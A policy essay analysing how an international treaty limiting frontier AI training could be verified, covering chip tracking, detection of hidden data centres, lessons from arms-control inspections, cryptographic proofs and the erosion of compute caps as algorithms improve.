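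Inspectors can manage without better monitoring technology if they can insist that chips be switched off. The draft treaty requires operators to do this whenever the technical body can't be sure what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard this first task as solvable already. That's reasonable, because inspectors can easily tell whether a data centre is running. But people and companies rely on those chips for AI services and would be reluctant to lose them. Better monitoring would let more chips stay on, so fewer services would be lost.

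Inference may become harder to permit safely than the draft assumes. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the leading companies' research. Inspectors might therefore need to know what existing models are being used for, as well as whether chips are training new ones. A sensor that only distinguishes training from inference couldn't detect how a model is being used.

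### Following every new chip

AI chips come from an unusually concentrated industry. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic to memory. Probably only two or three plants run the manufacturing process that most AI chips use. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

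Inspectors could therefore start at a small number of factories. Under the draft, they would count the chips there and follow them through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installed them at a declared site. To move chips later, an owner would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write chips off and then repair them. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track what it made.

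The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh vehicles on their way out and X-ray some of them. Taiwan's status is awkward because China doesn't recognise it as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

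China is developing its own supply chain, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Secret factories are less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and will remain so for some years. They consider tracking new chips feasible, and note that governments could stop all production if tracking failed. Tracking would require excellent record-keeping.

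If 1% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips went untracked, the missing 200,000 or so would be enough for twenty hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Smuggling has already made many chips hard to track down. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls. The tenfold range suggests that outsiders know little about the trade.

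A treaty might prevent chip smuggling better than export controls have. Under export controls, smugglers have to evade the seller's government, but the buyer's government may welcome the chips. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to stop the trade, and inspectors would track each chip after its sale. But if the buyer's government wanted to cheat, smugglers would still have its help. Tracking newly made chips also wouldn't recover those that have already disappeared.

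### Finding the chips nobody declared

According to the research group Epoch AI, there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and 15.7 million of them can be traced to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is their rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it depends on their judgement of how many more chips could be traced.

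Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified sites that hold only about 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Inspectors with legal powers could find many more sites by demanding sales records and interviewing the technicians who build and cool data centres.

Satellites are the first tool for finding undeclared sites. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is hard to disguise on a large site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

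Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in its sample.

Electricity records can help detect forbidden AI development, but they don't show whether power is being used for AI. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 MW range from 335 to 1,325, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone. A violator could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points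 out that some naval reactors produce over 100 MW, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. It also reports that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for three years, a 10 MW site will be able to do about four times as much computing as it can now, without being any easier to see by satellite.

These figures are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tries to hide data centres, inspectors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to hide.

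*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The chips would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over up to nine hectares. Power and cooling would be manageable, and in most coastal waters the current would disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

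Repairs would be the main difficulty with running a secret AI cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix these faults by unplugging and cleaning parts by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed underwater pod. A state could install a lot of spare equipment, but it would still need special ships to lay the power cables. Perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world could do this, so inspectors could track them.

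Teague and colleagues think a cheat would do better with a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Lorries could deliver the chips with other goods, and staff could come and go without attracting attention. Once finished, the building would be easier to find than a pod on the seabed, but its construction would be much easier to hide.

Workers might reveal a hidden data centre that satellites miss, since building and running one takes builders, electricians, suppliers and AI researchers. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and protect their families. Scher and colleagues argue that some staff would have a personal motive to report a secret project, since they might fear superintelligence themselves. It is unclear how well this would work, because a government can choose loyal people and tell each of them very little.

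Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If satellites, financial records and whistleblowers each had a 50% chance of missing a site, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But all three could fail together on a site under a military base, because the military can hide the building, pay for it from a secret budget and staff it with people who have security clearances. Multiplying the chances would therefore make inspectors overconfident about finding the sites that matter most.

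The 10 MW detection limit is also uncertain, and the true limit could be lower or higher. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that active concealment has had little study. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

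### What could 10,000 hidden chips do?

An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Large training runs never reach that maximum, so this estimate assumes 40% of it. Ten thousand H100s would then perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or 10^25 in a month. The table gives the time that sites of different sizes would need.

| H100s at the site | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
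|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 29 days | 9.6 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 9.6 months |
| 100,000 | 130–150 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit in three days. In twelve days it could perform as many operations as were used to train DeepSeek-R1, and in nine to ten months it could reach 10^26 operations. Under President Biden, the United States required companies to report training runs above that level. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed for a given capability has been falling by about two thirds a year, so a run of that size would produce a much more capable model now than in 2023, when the rule appeared.

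The site's owners could do harm without training anything. If they had a copy of a powerful existing model, they could run it on the chips to carry out cyberattacks or forbidden AI research. A limit on training FLOP doesn't cover such work, which could start as soon as the chips were on.

But 10,000 H100s would take eight years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and many of the chips would wear out in that time. A long run would also leave little capacity for experiments or for serving large numbers of users. Developers need computing for tests and failed attempts too, so a secret project would take longer than its final training run. If inspectors controlled new production, the owners would find it hard to replace broken chips or add more.

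The shorter a training run is, the better detection has to be. To have a 95% chance of catching a 9.6-month run before it finished, inspectors would need about a 27% chance of finding it each month, assuming the months were independent. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes one month, so they would need the full 95% in that month. They would have more time if the violator still had to build the site and collect the chips, but not if the site was already running in secret when the treaty took effect.

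A state might also have several hidden sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train one model across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could then perform 10^26 FLOP in a month, though each would be no more visible than a single site of that size. But more sites would mean more staff and more deliveries, and finding one site might lead inspectors to the others.

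Violations of a high cap on training compute are much easier to detect than violations of a low one. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs only above 10^27 FLOP. To break that limit within ten months, a violator would need about 100,000 H100s, which even a state would find hard to hide. To break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time, it would need about 100, which fit in a shipping container. The lower limit leaves more room for algorithms to improve before models below it become dangerous, but inspectors couldn't be confident that everyone was complying.

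## Would rivals accept the inspections that detection needs?

The estimates of what inspectors could find assume that governments would let them in. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may limit verification before technology does. Even a government that intends to comply can have good reasons to object, because an inspector checking that a data centre stays within a cap may also learn what else the site does, how its engineers train their models and where a missile would do the most damage.

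Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals would be better off agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state could prove its good behaviour by letting the other side inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman argue that this openness would also make the state easier to beat.

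### How inspections can rule out a deal

In their model, two states bargain over something they both want, and one of them can secretly invest in a new weapon. The investment is costly and may fail, but if it succeeds, that state can demand more. The other state can offer concessions or do something costly, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. Without an agreement, the first state invests, which may lead to a war or an arms race. Under an agreement, the first state gives up the weapon in return for better terms and chooses whether to let the other state monitor it.

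An agreement must meet two requirements at once. Under the transparency requirement, the monitoring state must have a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. That chance must be higher when the weapon is quick to build or would matter a great deal. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement.

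If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the parties can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the inspected state cooperates. An invented example shows how an open deal on AI could fail. Suppose that a state is deterred from cheating only if the chance of being caught is at least 80%, and that keeping the agreement is worth 6 to the inspecting state.

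| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Value to the inspecting state of exploiting what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 40% | 0 |
| Counting chips at declared sites | 65% | 2 |
| Reading records of what the chips did | 85% | 5 |
| Examining code and models | 95% | 15 |

Of the possible levels of access, only access to the records works. Counting chips would catch too few cheats, and examining the models would tempt the inspecting state to leave the agreement with what it had learned. If the records revealed secrets worth 7 instead of 5, no level of access would work, even if both states preferred an agreement to a race. Access to models is especially dangerous in AI because a government that copies a model's weights has the model, whereas it would still have to build a missile after learning how one works.

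In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed no secrets, however tempting the weapon. Inspectors could go everywhere and would report cheating at once, so the monitoring state could respond at least as well as if it had never signed. This affects how to read the estimates of hidden capacity, because some sites are hard to find due to the small size of chips and others because no government will let foreigners search its military bases.

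### What three governments were hiding

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

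Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the two countries would have avoided the war. This claim is harder to establish, because Iraq did mean to restart its programmes and American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

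Still, the rule that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI, presuming a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, would have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq. Likewise, if China turned down a treaty with strict inspections, that wouldn't prove it had planned to cheat.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly to protect a different secret, its military weakness. The great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, as they did with the Japanese and Italian cruisers, but the British Admiralty expected to notice large ones. Armies and air forces were harder to check, since conscripts could quickly become soldiers and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to check them in defeated Germany, but inspections of Britain's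 own forces would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

A country that is behind in AI could have the same worry. If it gave its rival an honest count of its chips, the rival would learn how little it had to fear from a race.

The Cold War cases come closest to an experiment, because the trade-off changed while the rivals stayed the same. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT I to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without going there. Satellites weren't enough for intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile. In the first round of talks on banning them, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any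 time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets.

The two sides settled on much narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors. Votkinsk still built missiles that the treaty allowed, so the Americans devised a check at the exit, using a sensor that could identify the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under these rules, but both governments thought the remaining risk acceptable.

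Better inspection design was only part of the reason. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals wanted secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The trade-off therefore depends partly on what leaders believe inspectors could exploit and on who advises them. Gorbachev's wider reforms may also explain part of the change.

### Missiles, breweries and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two features of a technology to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on both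 features.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe consider four things when judging how easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart: its physical form, how its makers develop it, how its users deploy it and how fast they can convert it. AI data centres do badly on all four, since an operator can turn a civilian site into a military one by loading a different program. One cluster may also serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers. This puts them in the bottom right corner, the "dead zone".

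Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful about inspecting large AI clusters, and places them between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is at least a physical installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing body to verify compliance, but Daley points out that negotiators who tried to add verification also quarrelled over commercial confidentiality, biodefence research and export controls.

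How hard an AI agreement is to inspect also depends on the rule. A cap on all large training runs removes the need to tell military from civilian models, but inspectors checking it would still have to enter buildings that hold many secrets belonging to others. A limit on chips requires less access. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs at a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning the material into weapons could require access to many military bases.

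The INF arrangement would suit chip factories much better than data centres. Inspectors at the gate of a packaging plant could count outgoing chips without seeing how the plant made them. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre would find mostly electricity going in and data coming out.

Inspections would also pose different risks to China and the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a secretive state more than one where a free press already reports on most of what inspectors would see, and where private firms own the sites. By that reasoning, China has more to lose. But American companies have the most capable models, so there is more to steal in an American data centre. Each government can sincerely believe that equal access would favour the other.

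### Three inspections a year, or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

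Neither number was a scientific finding. If there are 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random, three visits give them a 28% chance of visiting at least one test, and seven give them a 55% chance. Real inspectors would do better, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Whether three visits are enough depends on how much a government thinks a few secret tests would help the cheat, and how much spying it will tolerate in return for a better chance of catching them.

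Daley takes this lesson from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. One dispute was about muffling a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and said that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught. Both sides had technical arguments, and the science didn't settle the dispute.

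A vote on an AI treaty would probably go the same way. An opponent could say that inspectors might miss 10,000 chips, a supporter could reply that those chips are far too few for the largest training runs, and both would be right. Daley expects some objections to reveal real defects and others to be attempts to defeat the agreement by demanding a certainty that no inspector can provide.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

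Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make these disputes worse, because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also find other things in the same data. Regular reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is in an emergency. A rival can combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, or store it until it has better AI to analyse it.

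Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears such inferences hands over less data, so its rival is less sure that the government is complying. Domestic opponents in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

The invented numbers from earlier show how this could happen. Suppose better analysis of a state's records raises the chance of catching it cheating from 85% to 95%, but also raises the value of the secrets in those records from 5 to 7. Monitoring has improved, but the deal is no longer possible. Better analysis might also let inspectors catch 80% of cheats from chip counts and satellite images, while exposing secrets worth only 3. The parties could then agree on this lighter form of access. Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to data that the inspected state must hand over. Better monitoring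 from outside may reduce the need for inspectors, as satellites did before SALT I.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to reveal evidence of compliance without revealing other secrets. The sensor at Votkinsk is a simple example. For AI, a technical body would specify what each device could reveal, try to extract more from it by asking repeated questions and combining the answers, and limit how long anyone could keep the data. The inspected state could check what inspectors had collected and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that filterability could work for frontier computing against a state's intelligence services.

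He also doesn't claim that it would give rivals a reason to agree. His main example is a mild bargain in which each side only declares its large training runs and lets the other monitor them. But he thinks a leader that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to give its rival even that much warning.

### Proving compliance without showing the model

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn general goals into specific claims that the other side can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight could include audits and site visits. Cryptography can prove that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, and infrastructure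 can include monitoring devices built into chips or data centres. Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

Human oversight is the most mature method, since states have used inspectors for decades, but it also exposes the most secrets. Confidential computing, one of the methods meant to protect secrets, is already on sale. A chip with this feature runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read, and produces a signed record of which program it ran. Inspectors could use it to run an agreed test on a secret model and receive only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, considers this possible today with recent Nvidia chips, on a limited scale and for less sensitive computing.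 For the most sensitive work, it expects that a large-scale system may take a few years of intense effort.

Lawfare is more optimistic. It describes a pilot by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the privacy software developer OpenMined, and says the approach could be used at scale now. But the participants wanted the pilot to succeed. A government that wanted to cheat could take its own chips apart, and current chips aren't secure against a state. Each government may also suspect hardware that the other designed. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device to work without a processor that both sides trust.

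Rivals could reduce that suspicion by developing the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. There is a nuclear precedent, though it was slow. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the comprehensive test ban.

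If this work succeeds, it could ease much of the trade-off at declared sites. It would also answer the objection, which Chatham House attributes to China, that verification would expose confidential weights. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can prove claims about a model without revealing its weights.

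Cryptography can't find an undeclared data centre, however, because undeclared chips produce no proofs. Inspectors would have to enter a military base to rule out a secret site beneath it, and they faced the same problem with Saddam's palaces. Governments may also insist on keeping some declared military sites closed, and one closed site with 10,000 H100s would be enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the agreement limits the number of chips, no filter can show inspectors the evidence of compliance while hiding the military secret, because both are the same number.

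Tracking chips from the factory onward would help more with this problem. If fewer chips are missing, inspectors have to ask to see fewer secret places.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Public statements from both governments have mostly been about talking and testing. Bessent said in November 2026 that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Xi has called for "technological monitoring" and early warning to prevent loss of control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That could mean each country monitoring its own companies.

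Beijing has reasons to suspect American inspectors in particular. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might also work out which were smuggled and tell the officials who enforce American export controls. Iraq had a similar, justified fear about what inspectors would do with their information.

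The two governments have at least discussed opening more sensitive places. In October 2026 Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported informal talks about visits to American nuclear laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and one source said China had raised the idea. The United States would also be open to discussing visits to nuclear test sites. But China still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal, and an arranged visit to a site the host chose is much less intrusive than a search for hidden chips.

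American officials have focused on whether they could check what China is doing. When Vice President Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, in a remark quoted by Cankaya and colleagues. Sacks has said that the United States can't verify what China does. Inspections could address both concerns, but China would expect the same access to American data centres. In the INF talks, American officials gave up on inspections anywhere at any time when they imagined Soviet inspectors in their own factories.

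## How long could a limit on computing power keep working?

Even if both governments let inspectors in and neither cheated, a cap on the computing power used in training runs would gradually lose its effect. Researchers keep finding better ways to select data, adjust a model's weights and use each chip, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. If the cap stays the same, it may prevent dangerous models when it takes effect but allow them a few years later.

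### How fast a fixed cap loosens

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models' scores on many tests onto a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs a sixth as much computing power to match a model trained a year earlier. Scher and colleagues use a slower estimate of about threefold a year.

Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This is the price of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper. It affects how many people could afford to run a dangerous model, but how long a training cap keeps working depends on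 the computing power needed to build such a model.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents when a treaty begins. The table shows how long it would be before smaller sites could train such a model in the same number of months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10,000 are enough after | 1,000 are enough after | 100 are enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
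| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If the computing power needed for the project falls by a factor of six each year, it will reach 10,000 H100-equivalents after about 15 months. That is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. If it falls by a factor of two each year, reaching that size will take more than three years.

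Efficiency may also improve faster than it has in the past. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If sixfold gains in efficiency arrived every six months instead of every year, the drop from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take less than eight months. However, METR's figure covers all progress in capabilities, including any that came from using more computing power.

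A treaty might also slow the improvements that undermine it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If the treaty bans large experiments, some of the most valuable ideas will go untested.

Capability added after the first stage of training is harder to limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps further training separately. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It with the same thresholds, restricts research on certain training methods, which it defines to exclude techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. An operator could therefore get more out of an old model by finding better prompts, without coming near the cap.

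### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten found specific thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
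|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The strictest ban sets its limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. If training became six times more efficient each year, the gains would make up that difference in just under four years. A model that took 10^27 FLOP to train at the start would take less than 10^24 after four years.

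Miotti and colleagues would also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. Those are roughly the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. At the lower speed, 10^27 operations would take more than three years, so the speed limit would constrain most projects more than the training cap would.

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how these thresholds compared with the computing power used to train the best models. Then Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A ban at 10^27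 FLOP would have been at least ten times too high to cover any of these models.

The licensing rules in the same proposals would have covered those above 10^25. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold may newly cover more of its own models than of theirs.

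Developers had already stayed below 10^27 FLOP for commercial reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth. Instead, GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of chips and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have changed OpenAI's plans at that point, because the company had already decided against a run that large.

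On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A, the scenario for a pause from 2035, assumes countries can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. A reply pointed out that Kaplan was describing only most Claude models, and that the largest may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

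The worry is still justified. In under ten months, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could have trained some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Its owners would also have needed computing power for experiments and knowledge of Anthropic's methods.

### Lowering the cap every year

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two to hold capability steady.

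Negotiators could write a schedule for lowering the cap into the treaty, but they would have to guess how quickly algorithms will improve. If they assumed a threefold improvement each year and the true rate was sixfold, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. Officials could correct the schedule as they learned more, but the companies that know most about the latest algorithms keep them secret. Outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude until Anthropic corrected them.

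The companion draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, by majority vote if its members couldn't agree within 24 hours. This process is fast enough to keep up with improvements in algorithms. But in the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block changes to an outdated cap that benefited its companies.

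A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because a smaller hidden site is enough to exceed it, and many more people can afford a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement becomes harder still with more efficient chips and with methods for training across scattered or consumer hardware.

Even the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored would become a problem. At first, they would need about four years to train a model at the cap of 10^24 operations. After a year of sixfold progress, they could train a model as capable as that in eight months, and after two years in about six weeks. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall along with the cap, and inspectors would eventually have to look for single machines.

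Tracking every new chip would keep hidden stockpiles from growing, but better algorithms would make the chips already hidden more useful. If each year a tenth of the chips in a hidden cluster failed and algorithms became six times as efficient, the cluster could do more than five times as much useful training after one year.

### Could a treaty limit capability directly?

A limit on what models can do wouldn't loosen as algorithms improved. It could be based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) and published the company's own figures. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Better pre-training algorithms wouldn't get around the limit,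 because they would lower the loss.

It is hard to know where to set the limit. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models' loss fell below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance that they would appear at that level. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, published in thezvi, also objects that companies divide up text differently and use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

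Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but objected to relying on loss, because training after the first stage can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which is based on one from Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
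| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
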